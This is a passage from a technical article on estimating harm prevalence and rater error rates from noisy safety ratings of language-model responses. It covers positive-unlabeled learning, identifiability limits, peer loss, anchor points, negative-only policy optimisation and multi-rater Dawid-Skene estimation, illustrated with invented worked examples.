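Kiryo and colleagues assume two independent samples, one of positive examples and one of unlabeled examples drawn from the whole population. A developer would have such data after combining an archive of confirmed incidents with a random sample of ordinary traffic. Harm is then as common in the unlabeled sample as in the traffic.

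Ordinary rating produces a single sample, which the raters divide into flagged and passed responses. The passed responses contain a smaller share of harm than the overall traffic because raters have removed some of the harmful ones. In the batch of 1,000, 20 of the 970 passed responses are harmful, or 2.1%, compared with 5% overall. "Average B over all" must therefore include all 1,000 responses. A developer who averages over only the 970 passed ones subtracts a 5% share of harm from a set that contains 2.1%.

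Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, measured how this mistake affects accuracy on 18 datasets. Correcting it takes one line of code. When only 10% of the positive examples had labels, the correction made little difference and often slightly reduced accuracy. When 90% had labels, it raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 67.8% to 99.2%.

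On a hate-speech dataset with 11% positive examples, the figures were 89.7% and 88.8%. A model that called everything benign would have scored about 89%, so accuracy is a weak test of either version. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) warns that the same mismatch makes published comparisons unfair to methods designed for two samples.

One advantage of a single rated sample is that its share of flagged responses equals π(1 − m), so a developer who learns either the prevalence π or the miss rate m can calculate the other. When the samples are separate, the number of confirmed incidents depends on how many the developer chose to collect, so it provides no information about how often raters miss harm.

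### A few false alarms

When harm is rare, a small false-alarm rate is enough to make many flags wrong. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, give a formula for the share of labelled positives that are genuine, which in the terms used here is

share of flags that are correct = (1 − m)π / [(1 − m)π + f(1 − π)]

With a miss rate of 0.4, this gives:

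| Prevalence | Flags correct if f = 0.5% | Flags correct if f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 97% |
| 5% | 86% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 13% |

So treating a flag as proof may be reasonable for a dataset that a developer has filled with harmful material, but not for ordinary traffic labeled by the same raters.

With the original 49 flags, a developer who knew that m was 0.4 but assumed no false alarms would estimate the prevalence at 0.049/0.6 = 8.2% instead of the true 5%. A developer who knew the prevalence would treat the 49 flagged responses as representing 50 harmful ones, but about 19 of those 50 would be benign. As before, false alarms distort the ranking only if they depend on the content.

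Jain and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the data determine neither the prevalence nor the share of flags that are genuine. But the developer can have experts review every flag, since this batch has only 49 flags, compared with 951 passes. If the developer then moved the 19 false alarms the experts found back to the unlabeled pile, every remaining flag would be correct. Such a review is worthwhile because the earlier estimates for Google's raters differ widely, with one putting the share of wrong flags at no more than 2% and the other at no less than 11%.

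### When raters flag only obvious harm

Reviewing the flags doesn't show whether raters catch all kinds of harm equally often. In the earlier example, raters flagged 27 of 35 obviously harmful responses and 3 of 15 subtly harmful ones. Obvious cases made up 70% of the harmful responses but 90% of the correct flags, so the flagged responses did not represent harmful responses as a whole.

Suppose the reward model can recognise both groups, and the developer knows that the average miss rate is 0.4. Dividing by 0.6 gives the subtly harmful responses a 33% probability of harm, although all of them are harmful. The obviously harmful ones get 129%. A figure above 100% shows that the assumed miss rate is too high for some responses. But the developer might just cap it at 100% and leave the subtly harmful responses at 33%.

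Estimating the miss rate from the flags makes the problem worse. The average flag probability over the 30 flagged responses is 71%, because most of them are obvious cases and the harms that raters miss most often are the least represented. Using Elkan and Noto's method, the developer would therefore estimate a miss rate of 29% and a prevalence of 4.2%.

The ranking can still be correct. Bekker and Davis describe a "probabilistic gap" assumption, under which positive examples that look more like negatives are less likely to be labeled. If raters' chance of catching harm rises with p(x), so does the flag probability, and the order is preserved. But the tenfold overdose violates this assumption too. If raters catch it 20% of the time, it ranks as less harmful than a borderline response that has a 50% chance of being harmful and that raters flag 30% of the time.

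If raters never flag benign responses, even harm that they catch only 20% of the time ranks above every response that is certainly benign. Trustworthy flags therefore prevent the mistake in the earlier example, where subtle harm ranked below benign text only because raters flagged some of the benign text for sounding alarming. But harm that raters never flag is still indistinguishable from benign text.

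*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) acknowledges that the assumption often fails in practice and proposes a test for it. A developer whose data violate the assumption has no easy substitute. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current methods for biased labels either estimate each example's chance of being labeled or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labels arise.

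Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, attempt this estimation for language models, using actions such as copying a response. "Positive" means that the user was satisfied. Copying indicates satisfaction, but not copying is weak evidence of dissatisfaction, since people rarely copy casual conversation even if they enjoy it. Reports of harmful responses would have the same structure, except that "positive" would mean that the response was harmful.

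Wang and colleagues train one model to predict whether the user is satisfied and another to predict whether a satisfied user would act. They prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of satisfaction and action, given the feedback, are correct. This condition is hard to meet because only the product of the two predictions can be checked against the feedback. The loss is also symmetric in the two models, so swapping their predictions would fit the feedback equally well. In their experiments, simulated users' tendency to act depended on their true preference, so the results don't show whether the method can detect subtle harm.

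### Rewards for robots, 2019–2020

Researchers in robotics had already used positive-unlabeled learning to train reward models, with "positive" meaning success. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) starts from a technique in which a network learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a robot's, and the robot earns reward for behaviour that looks like the expert's. The technique treats everything the robot does as failure. As the robot improves, the network can tell the two apart only by irrelevant details of the scene, so the robot's successes earn little reward.

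Xu and Denil instead treated the robot's behaviour as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures and trained the network with the non-negative risk. They also used the method to identify situations where an ordinary reward model was unreliable, and set the reward to zero there. They report large improvements over the original technique on a standard benchmark and two simulated manipulation tasks.

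Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, trained a simulated robot arm entirely on stored data. Each of the four tasks had 8,000 episodes, of which only 161 to 298 counted as demonstrations of success. On a block-sliding task, the arm scored 214 with positive-unlabeled learning and 173 without it, compared with 312 for an arm trained on the true rewards. When the reward was 1 for demonstrations and 0 for everything else, it scored 58.

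These experiments were an easier test of the method than harm ratings would be, because Żołna and colleagues picked the demonstrations at random from the successful episodes, which ensured that the central assumption held.

### Learning only from rejections

A developer can also train the policy on flags alone, without a corrected reward model. Xu, He and colleagues published such a method, NOPO, in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (November 2026). They study automatic checks of code, logic puzzles and mathematics. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. They call a rejected answer "negative", so their trusted negatives correspond to flagged harmful responses.

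Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used, makes answers that pass more probable whenever others in the group fail, even if the passing answers are wrong. NOPO never rewards a passing answer directly. For each rejected answer, it calculates

Δ = ln(probability under the current policy) − ln(probability under the original model)

loss = (2/β) ln(1 + e^(βΔ))

where β is 0.1. Reducing this loss makes the rejected answer less probable. The pressure on the log-probability is 2σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function. It equals 1 when the answer is as probable as it was originally and falls to 0.24 once Δ reaches −20. Without this slackening, training might keep pushing down answers that the policy already almost never gives.

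NOPO then multiplies the loss by a group weight, the share of the group's answers that passed. The weight is 0.75 if 12 of 16 answers pass and about 0.06 if only one does. It is zero if none pass, because the policy has produced no plausible alternative to move toward. The policy therefore learns nothing from a prompt when raters flag all its responses, which might frustrate a safety developer, but the same is true of GRPO.

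Xu and colleagues measured the errors of each check against complete test suites or known answers. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, the smaller of two models, with wrong answers standing in for harmful responses. The last two columns show how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct after training.

| Benchmark | Check | Miss rate | Share of passed answers that were wrong | GRPO | NOPO |
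|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 12% | 65% | 15.9% | 19.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public tests | 11% | 24% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 9% | 21% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Rule checks | 65% | 73% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model checks itself | 88% | 46% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

The tests and rule checks raised no false alarms, because every correct answer must satisfy them. When the model checked its own mathematics, 96% of its rejections were correct, which works out to a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. The gain was smallest there, probably because the model rejected too few wrong answers for NOPO to learn much. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the self-check missed 91% of wrong answers, and GRPO did slightly better than NOPO on that benchmark. Averaged over all five benchmarks, NOPO led by about four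 percentage points with either model.

Much of NOPO's advantage came from the group weight. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO averaged 48.3%, negative-only training without the weight 49.4%, and NOPO 52.1%. Another method, which still rewarded passing answers but gave them a tenth of the weight of rejections, averaged 48.8%.

In these main results, the models were tested on the same problems they had trained on, though they had not seen the full tests or answers. NOPO's advantage also appeared on new problems. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B averaged 29.5% on three other code benchmarks with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO, slightly below its 23.7% before training.

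The choice of 16 attempts matters more for safety. With a single attempt on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B was correct 37.2% of the time after GRPO and 26.9% after NOPO. With 512 attempts, NOPO led 67.0% to 48.5%. NOPO preserved more varied answers, which helps when a program can test many candidates and keep one that works. A chatbot user usually sees one response, so the relevant measure is how often a single response is harmful, and the single-attempt results favour GRPO.

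No human raters took part, and people's flags would be less reliable than failed tests. With the error rates in the original batch, 19 of 49 flags would be wrong, and NOPO would make those benign responses less probable. If raters often flag frank safety warnings because they sound alarming, the policy could learn to stop giving those warnings. Even if every flag were correct, some of the probability removed from flagged responses could go to subtly harmful responses that raters pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that negative examples show a policy what to avoid but not where that probability should go.

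## What one set of ratings can and cannot reveal

If raters' errors depend only on whether a response is truly harmful, one flag or pass per response is enough to rank responses by their probability of harm. Deciding which responses are more likely harmful than benign, or estimating how much harm raters miss, generally also requires outside information, such as knowing that some kind of response is always harmful. If raters also miss subtle harm more often than obvious harm, the ratings aren't enough even to rank the responses.

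If raters never raise false alarms, a developer who knows the prevalence can calculate the miss rate, m. The developer can't do this when raters can make both errors and both m and the false-alarm rate, f, are unknown.

### Two worlds with the same ratings

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data allows only one value for it. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) formally defines a model as identifiable if no two different settings of it produce the same distribution of data. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to describe two possible worlds that differ in that quantity but produce the same distribution of ratings. Collecting more ratings won't help a developer choose between them, because the extra ratings would follow the same distribution in both.

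The table describes two such cases for a batch of 1,000 responses with 49 flags. The reward model can distinguish three kinds of response, but not responses of the same kind. The counts are expected values in an invented example.

| Kind of response | Number | Flagged | Harmful in World A (m = 0.40, f = 0.02) | Harmful in World B (m = 0.02, f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 31 | 18.6 (60%) | 31 (100%) | 19.0 (61%) |
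| Doubtful | 29 | 11.6 (40%) | 19 (66%) | 11.8 (41%) |
| Ordinary | 940 | 18.8 (2%) | 0 | 19.2 (2%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

World A has the raters from the original batch. World B has almost perfect raters, but harm is harder to predict from the reward model's inputs because some ordinary-looking responses are harmful and many alarming-looking ones are benign.

To minimize wrong verdicts, a developer should treat doubtful responses as harmful in World A, where 66% of them are harmful, and as benign in World B, where 41% are harmful. Both worlds have the same flags and the same prevalence, so the developer can't determine which policy to use from the flags, even knowing that 5% of all responses are harmful.

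### Why knowing the prevalence is not enough

Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates* that the problem is general. They assume that errors depend only on the true status, that J is positive, and that the developer knows the prevalence but neither error rate. Under these assumptions, every world that fits the ratings has the same best classifier (the one that makes the fewest errors) only if there are two classes and they are equally common. With three or more classes, such as grades of severity, the best classifier can differ between these worlds even when all the classes are equally common.

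In the terms used here, the proof for two classes takes four steps.

1. The best classifier calls a response harmful when p(x) is above one half, which corresponds to the earlier cut-off of t = f + J/2 = (1 − m + f)/2 for the flag probability. This lies halfway between the flag rate of benign responses, f, and that of harmful ones, 1 − m.
2. The developer can observe q, the share of all responses that raters flag. It equals π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f.
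3. Since the developer knows π, this equation gives m for any assumed value of f. Substituting it into the cut-off leaves t = [q − (1 − 2π)f] / (2π).
4. The unknown f drops out only if 1 − 2π is zero, which means that exactly half of the responses are harmful. The cut-off is then simply q.

For the batch of 1,000, step 3 gives a cut-off of t = 0.49 − 9f. This is 49% if raters raise no false alarms (f = 0), as in World B, and 31% if f = 0.02, as in World A.

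The factor of 9 arises because harmful responses are rare. Raising f by one percentage point adds 9.5 false alarms among the 950 benign responses. To keep the total at 49 flags, raters must catch 9.5 fewer of the 50 harmful responses, which raises m by 19 points. The flag rate therefore rises by 1 point for benign responses and falls by 19 for harmful ones, so the halfway point between the two rates falls by 9 points. With 500 responses of each type, the two rates would each change by 1 point in opposite directions, and the halfway point would not move.

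A small uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, f, matters more when harm is rarer. Suppose that only 0.5% of responses are harmful and raters flag 2.29% of all responses. If f is 2.0%, they miss 40% of the harmful responses, but if f is 1.8%, they miss almost none.

The theorem holds in general, but a particular set of ratings can reveal more. If raters never flag some kind of response, f must be zero, and the prevalence then determines m. The choice of cut-off also doesn't affect the verdicts if no response has a flag probability between the lowest and highest possible cut-offs, here 31% and 49%. The uncertainty about the cut-off is small when the classes are nearly equal in size. If 55% of the responses in BeaverTails were truly harmful, changing f from 0 to 15% would move the cut-off by only about 1.4 percentage points.

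For balanced classes, Bakshi and Maity propose weighting each flagged response by the share of passes and each passed response by the share of flags. In a simulation with equal classes and 2,500 training examples, this did as well as training on the true labels. When 35% of the examples were positive, a gap between the two methods remained even with large samples. They also point out that a developer who knows nothing about the prevalence cannot check that the classes are balanced.

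### Peer loss

Some methods nevertheless promise to learn from noisy labels without error rates. One is peer loss, which Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, adapted from schemes for rewarding honest reports that nobody can verify. For each response i, the method also draws two other responses, j and k, at random:

peer loss = loss(prediction for i, rating of i) − loss(prediction for j, rating of k)

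The second term compares a prediction with the rating of an unrelated response. A model that passes every response agrees with about 95% of the ratings in the batch, but it agrees just as often with the mismatched ratings, so its average peer loss is zero. To lower that loss, the model has to predict which responses raters flag.

Liu and Guo prove that the average peer loss on noisy ratings is J times the average peer loss on true labels. Rater errors therefore shrink the differences between models but don't change which model has the lowest peer loss. So the method works without the error rates, but its objective differs from the one in the theorem. When the loss counts wrong verdicts, the model with the lowest peer loss is the one with the lowest sum of its own miss rate and false-alarm rate.

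Consider two models that classify 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful:

| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Miss rate + false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 5 | 95 | 100 | 10% + 10% = 20% |
| Lenient model | 20 | 19 | 39 | 40% + 2% = 42% |

Peer loss favours the strict model, although the lenient one makes far fewer errors. A safety developer may well prefer the strict model too. But Liu and Guo's guarantee about total errors is very weak when harm is rare. If 5% of responses are harmful, it allows the trained model's error rate to exceed the lowest possible rate by as much as 90 percentage points, the difference between the two class shares.

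To minimise total errors, Liu and Guo multiply the second term by a weight, α. They acknowledge that the correct value depends on J. It is 0.42 in World A and 0.02 in World B. They suggest tuning α on validation data, which also had noisy labels in their experiments. Tuning on such data would choose the same α in both worlds, because the ratings are the same, so it would be wrong in at least one.

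They also suggest balancing the dataset first, but a developer who has only ratings can balance only the numbers of flagged and passed responses, not the numbers of harmful and benign ones. Suppose the developer keeps all 49 flagged responses from the original batch and 49 random passed ones. About 31 of these 98 responses (32%) are harmful. The selection also changes the error rates. In the smaller dataset, raters have missed only 3% of the harmful responses but flagged 28% of the benign ones.

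Liu and Guo report detailed results from their own tests of peer loss on six standard datasets, each with three combinations of error rates between 10% and 40%. Without balancing, peer loss was more accurate than ordinary training in all 18 cases. But the positive class made up at least 30% of each dataset, so these tests provide little evidence of how well peer loss works when 5% of responses or fewer are harmful.

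Bakshi and Maity also point out that peer loss may have no lower limit when used with cross-entropy, so training can keep reducing it by making the predictions more extreme. Their weighted method has the same goal but avoids this problem.

### Upper limits on the error rates

The ratings do put limits on m and f. Since J is positive and p(x) lies between 0 and 1, every flag probability, f + J p(x), lies between f and 1 − m. Therefore

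f ≤ lowest flag probability  and  m ≤ 1 − highest flag probability

*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) derives these limits. In Worlds A and B, the flag probabilities range from 2% to 60%, so f is at most 0.02 and m is at most 0.40.

Both limits are upper limits, so they can show that raters' error rates are low but not that they are high. If raters flag some kind of response 95% of the time, their miss rate is at most 5%. But if they flag no kind more than 60% of the time, they may be missing many harmful responses, or there may be no kind of response that is always harmful.

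A developer who knows the prevalence π can also find a lower limit on the miss rate m. Raters can't catch more harmful responses than they flag, so (1 − m)π is at most q, and m is at least 1 − q/π. In the two worlds, this limit is only 2%. If the developer knew that 10% of responses were harmful and raters still flagged only 4.9%, the raters must have missed at least half of the harmful responses.

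### Anchor points

The upper limits become exact if the data contain anchor points, which are responses certain to be harmful or certain to be benign. The flag probability is 1 − m for a response that is certain to be harmful, since p(x) is 1, and f for one that is certain to be benign. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which responses these are, because they have the highest and lowest flag probabilities.

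With both kinds of anchor, the developer can calculate m, f, the prevalence and p(x). In the example, m is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 and f is 0.02, so the prevalence is (q − f)/J = (0.049 − 0.02)/0.58 = 5%, and p(x) is (flag probability − 0.02)/0.58 for every response.

This calculation always describes World A. If World B is the real one, the developer will conclude that raters miss 40% of harm when they actually miss only 2%. The developer will also treat the 19 flags on ordinary responses as false alarms, although all 19 are correct, so the mistake is less cautious than it might seem.

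Scott, Blanchard and Handy stated the assumption behind anchors more generally in 2013, and *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) develops it at greater length. They call the harmful and benign classes "mutually irreducible" if no part of either class has the same mix of kinds as the whole of the other. World B violates this condition because a developer who could see the true labels could select about 40% of the harmful responses, almost all of them ordinary, so that their mix of kinds exactly matched that of the benign ones. World A satisfies it because no harmful response there is ordinary and no benign one is alarming.

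The condition is slightly weaker than having exact anchors. It requires only that p(x) come arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that for any set of ratings in which flagged and passed responses differ, exactly one mutually irreducible world fits. Of all the worlds that fit, it has the most rating error, measured as the share of wrong flags plus the share of wrong passes, and it separates the harmful and benign classes most sharply. Because such a world always exists, no set of ratings can contradict the assumption of mutual irreducibility.

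The strongest argument for making the assumption anyway comes from another of their theorems. Suppose a developer wants a rule for removing label noise that works on any data, treats the two classes alike, gives nearly the same result when the noise changes slightly, and recovers the same two classes after a little more noise is added. The only rule that meets all four requirements is the one that picks the mutually irreducible world. This is a good reason to assume mutual irreducibility by default, but it isn't evidence that the assumption holds for any particular group of raters.

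### Finding the extremes in practice

Even when anchors exist, the developer has to estimate the highest and lowest flag probabilities from limited data. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) warn that this requires a flexible model. A simple logistic regression can predict a flag probability close to 100% for an extreme input even when the labels are very noisy, and the developer would then conclude that raters miss almost nothing.

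Because single extreme predictions are unreliable, Menon and colleagues suggest using the 99th and 1st percentiles of the predicted probabilities instead. This can fail badly when harm is rare. If only five responses in 1,000 are harmful, the 99th percentile falls among the benign ones, and with f at 0.02, the developer would estimate that raters miss 98% of harm.

Their own experiments, on datasets without such rare classes, were more encouraging. On a spam dataset with error rates of 20% and 40%, a classifier that used estimated error rates misclassified 10.8% of the test examples, compared with 10.3% for one that used the true rates.

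Blanchard and colleagues had less success with the percentile method. In a dataset of handwritten digits, they made 10% of the labels in one class and 25% in the other wrong. The percentile method estimated these rates at 11% and 6%. A second method, based on the trade-off between a classifier's two error rates, estimated them at 13% and 26%.

The researchers also applied both methods to data from a radiation detector. The task was to tell neutrons from gamma rays, and nobody had the true labels. The estimated share of gamma rays in the sample meant to contain neutrons was 6.4% with the second method and 0.07% with percentiles. The researchers preferred the second method's results because they agreed with what physicists know about background radiation. A developer comparing two estimates of a miss rate would need similar outside knowledge.

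### Goals that need no error rates

For some purposes, the developer can ignore the error rates. For example, they don't affect how responses rank by probability of harm, as long as J is positive. Each kind of response has a different probability of being harmful in World A than in World B, but in both worlds alarming responses rank first, doubtful ones second and ordinary ones last.

Menon and colleagues prove a similar result for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common measure of ranking. It is the probability that a model gives a random harmful response a higher harm score than a random benign one, with ties counted as half. Let a be the share of flags that are wrong and b the share of passes that are wrong. If the developer tests the model against raters' flags instead of true labels, then

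measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

A model with a higher true AUC therefore also has a higher measured AUC, so the developer can choose the better of two models. But the developer cannot tell from the measured AUC how good that model is. In World A, 19 of the 49 flags and 20 of the 951 passes are wrong, so even a perfect ranking would score only 0.80. In World B, where almost every rating is correct, a model that scored 0.80 would be far from perfect.

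The same formula holds for balanced error, the average of a model's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Peer loss also minimises this error. To get the lowest balanced error, the developer flags every response whose flag probability is above q, the overall share of flags. In the example, q is 4.9%, which corresponds to a 5% probability of harm in both worlds, so the developer should flag all 60 alarming and doubtful responses in either world. This catches all 50 harmful responses in World A, but in World B it catches about 31 and misses 19.

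These results describe what a developer could learn from unlimited ratings. When ratings are limited, noise still increases error. On the spam dataset, label error rates of 20% and 40% raised the balanced error from 6.9% to 10.5%. On a dataset of handwritten digits, it rose only from 3.6% to 4.1%.

Balanced error is also rather inflexible. It treats a miss as (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, which is 19 times at a prevalence of 5% and 199 times at 0.5%. A developer might think a missed insult is twice as bad as a false alarm and a missed poison recipe 10,000 times as bad, but can't choose these weights without knowing more about the raters. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error is essentially the only measure of its kind with this immunity to arbitrary label noise.

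This explains why their positive results don't contradict Bakshi and Maity's theorem. Balanced error and total error are equal when half of the responses are harmful, which is the only case where the ratings are enough under the theorem. In other cases, whether they are enough depends on what the developer wants to know and is willing to assume. Every row of the table assumes that J is positive and that errors depend only on the true status.

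| Further assumption | Question | Do the ratings settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Which response is more likely to be harmful? | Yes |
| None | Which classifier has the lowest balanced error? | Yes |
| Known prevalence | Which classifier makes the fewest errors? | In general, only if half of the responses are harmful |
| Equal error rates | Which classifier makes the fewest errors? | Yes, with a cut-off of 50% |
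| No false alarms and known prevalence | What is the miss rate? | Yes |
| Anchors of both kinds | What are the error rates and the prevalence? | Yes |

### When errors depend on the content

All the positive results fail if raters miss some kinds of harm more often than others. The next two worlds also produce identical ratings, and neither has any false alarms.

| Kind of response | Number | Flagged | Harmful in World C | Missed in World C | Harmful in World D | Missed in World D |
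|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threats | 30 | 27 | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Crude jokes | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Calm advice on drug doses | 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Everything else | 770 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39 | 42 | 3 (7%) | 60 | 21 (35%) |

In World C, 2% of the advice on doses is bad, and raters catch all of it. In World D, 20% of the advice is dangerous, and raters miss 90% of it. Raters flag 2% of the advice in both worlds, so we could not tell which world is real even with a million more ratings.

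The ranking is no longer reliable either. A crude joke is more likely to be harmful than advice on doses in World C, but less likely in World D. A reward model trained on these flags will rank the jokes below the advice in both worlds.

World D contains anchors, since every open threat is harmful and everything in the last row is benign. But the developer can learn from the threats only that raters miss 10% of threats. Learning the prevalence wouldn't solve the problem either. If the developer discovered that 60 responses were harmful, they could rule out World C but still wouldn't know where the 18 missed ones were. The missed responses could just as well be among the 770 that nobody flagged.

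The ambiguity is in fact almost unlimited. Take any response with a flag probability r strictly between 0 and 1, and guess any probability of harm p, also strictly between 0 and 1. Then choose a small positive number d and set the error rates for that response to

m(x) = 1 − r − d(1 − p)  and  f(x) = r − dp

Substituting these into the formula for content-dependent errors gives a flag probability of exactly r for any value of p. The discrimination for that response is d, which is positive, so the guess doesn't require raters who do worse than chance. Unless the developer knows or assumes something about how errors vary with content, the ratings are compatible with any such guess about which responses are harmful.

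Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by assuming that each response has its own error rates. They prove that one label per item is then never enough, and that two classes require at least three labels per item. To avoid paying for more labels, they generate extra ones from the labels of similar items. Their method performed competitively on several image benchmarks, but it could not distinguish World C from World D, because its only inputs would be the responses and their ratings, which are the same in both.

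### Are there anchors for subtle harm?

Liu and Tao think anchors, the examples that certainly belong to one class, are easy to find because examples far from the boundary between two classes are very likely to qualify. Nguyen and colleagues list the existence of anchors among the assumptions that might not always hold in practice.

For harm ratings, benign anchors should be easy to find, since hardly anyone would doubt that a correct answer to a simple sum is harmless. Open threats and explicit instructions for violence are plausible harmful anchors. Some subtle harms, such as the tenfold overdose, could also serve as anchors, but there may be none among borderline jokes.

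The greater difficulty is that obviously harmful responses will nearly always have the highest flag probability. In the earlier example of content-dependent errors, raters flagged 77% of obviously harmful responses, 20% of subtly harmful ones, 25% of alarming but benign ones and 1% of the rest. A developer who relied on anchors would estimate a miss rate of 23%, but the average miss rate was 40%, and the rate for subtle harm was 80%.

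That calculation would also estimate the prevalence at 5.1%, very close to the true 5%, but only because two mistakes nearly cancel. It would give each subtly harmful response only a 25% probability of harm, and each alarming but benign response a 32% probability.

A developer could look for a separate anchor for each kind of harm, meaning a group of answers that are all harmful in that way. Suppose the reward model can recognise a cluster of answers about drug doses, and raters flag 20% of them. Raters miss 80% of the harmful answers if the whole cluster recommends an overdose, but they may miss none if only one in five does. The developer can't tell from the flags which is true, so someone who knows the safe dose has to read the answers.

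## What repeated ratings and expert checks add

If three or more raters judge each response and their errors are unrelated, a developer can estimate each rater's miss rate and false-alarm rate without knowing which responses are harmful. But raters who overlook the same harm will look more accurate than they are, and adding more of them won't correct this. To find shared misses, someone with better information has to check responses that the raters passed, and when harm is rare, they have to check many.

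### Three raters and seven unknowns

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their model gives each rater a separate miss rate and false-alarm rate. It assumes that raters' misses are independent of one another among harmful responses, and that their false alarms are independent among benign ones.

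Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count the unknowns such a model has to estimate. With R raters, there are two error rates per rater plus the prevalence, for a total of 2R + 1. A response can receive 2^R patterns of flags and passes. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only 2^R − 1 of them are independent.

| Raters | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
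|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three is therefore the smallest number of raters that can be enough. The information comes from how often they agree. Let c₁₂ be the share of responses that raters 1 and 2 both flag, minus the share they would both flag if their flags were unrelated. Under the model,

c₁₂ = π(1 − π) J₁J₂

where J₁ and J₂ are the two raters' discriminations. Two raters with m = 0.40 and f = 0.02 would both flag about 18.4 responses in the batch of 1,000, but unrelated flags would coincide on only 2.4. Three raters provide three such equations, and combining them gives c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = π(1 − π)J₁². The share of responses that all three flag then provides the prevalence, and each rater's overall flag rate provides the rest. The method breaks down if one of the three has a J of zero, because that rater's flags agree with the others'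 only by chance.

The ratings remain ambiguous because they also fit a model in which the names "harmful" and "benign" are exchanged. In that mirror image, 95% of responses are harmful, every rater has a miss rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 60%, and every J changes from 0.58 to −0.58. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that specifying the direction for one informative rater is enough to resolve this. A developer who knows that a single rater does better than chance can therefore rule out the mirror image for all of them.

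Dawid and Skene used the EM algorithm to find the estimates. It starts with a guess about each response, such as the majority vote, and calculates error rates from these guesses. It then uses those rates to revise the probability that each response is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Walter and Irwig applied the model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had looked for thickening of the lung lining. The readers' estimated miss rates were 24%, 36% and 25%, their estimated false-alarm rates were 1% to 4%, and the estimated prevalence was 5.4%. Treating the majority opinion as the truth would have given miss rates of only 15%, 25% and 16%. But the model's miss-rate estimates were imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few men had the condition.

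### Two raters and two populations

Two raters can be enough to estimate error rates if they judge responses from two populations with different prevalences. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both populations. That leaves six unknowns, four error rates and two prevalences. Each population supplies three frequencies, which gives six equations.

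Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis among 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the two tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. (These patients came from the same sanatorium study, so this is not a fully independent check.)

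If an AI developer applied this method to ordinary traffic and a test set with a lot of harmful material, the assumption of constant error rates would probably fail, because people tend to miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. Suppose two raters each have m = 40% and f = 2% on traffic with 5% harm, but both rates are 12% on a test set with 50% harm. The method would estimate a miss rate of 19% and a prevalence of 2.7% in the traffic. These errors would not show up as a poor fit, because the method's six unknowns can match the six observed frequencies exactly.

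### Combining the votes

If three independent raters with m = 0.40 and f = 0.02 each judged the batch of 1,000, the expected counts would be:

| Flags received | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 1.1 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 14.4 | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 894.1 | 897.3 |

A majority vote misses the harmful responses in the last two rows, which make up 35% of all harmful responses. It almost eliminates false alarms, which were already uncommon. Flagging a response whenever any rater flags it misses only 6% of harmful responses but raises the false-alarm rate to about 6%. This rule makes 59 mistakes in total, compared with 19 for the majority vote, so it is better only if a miss is at least 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

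| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 40% | 2% | 0.58 |
| At least two of three | 35% | 0.1% | 0.65 |
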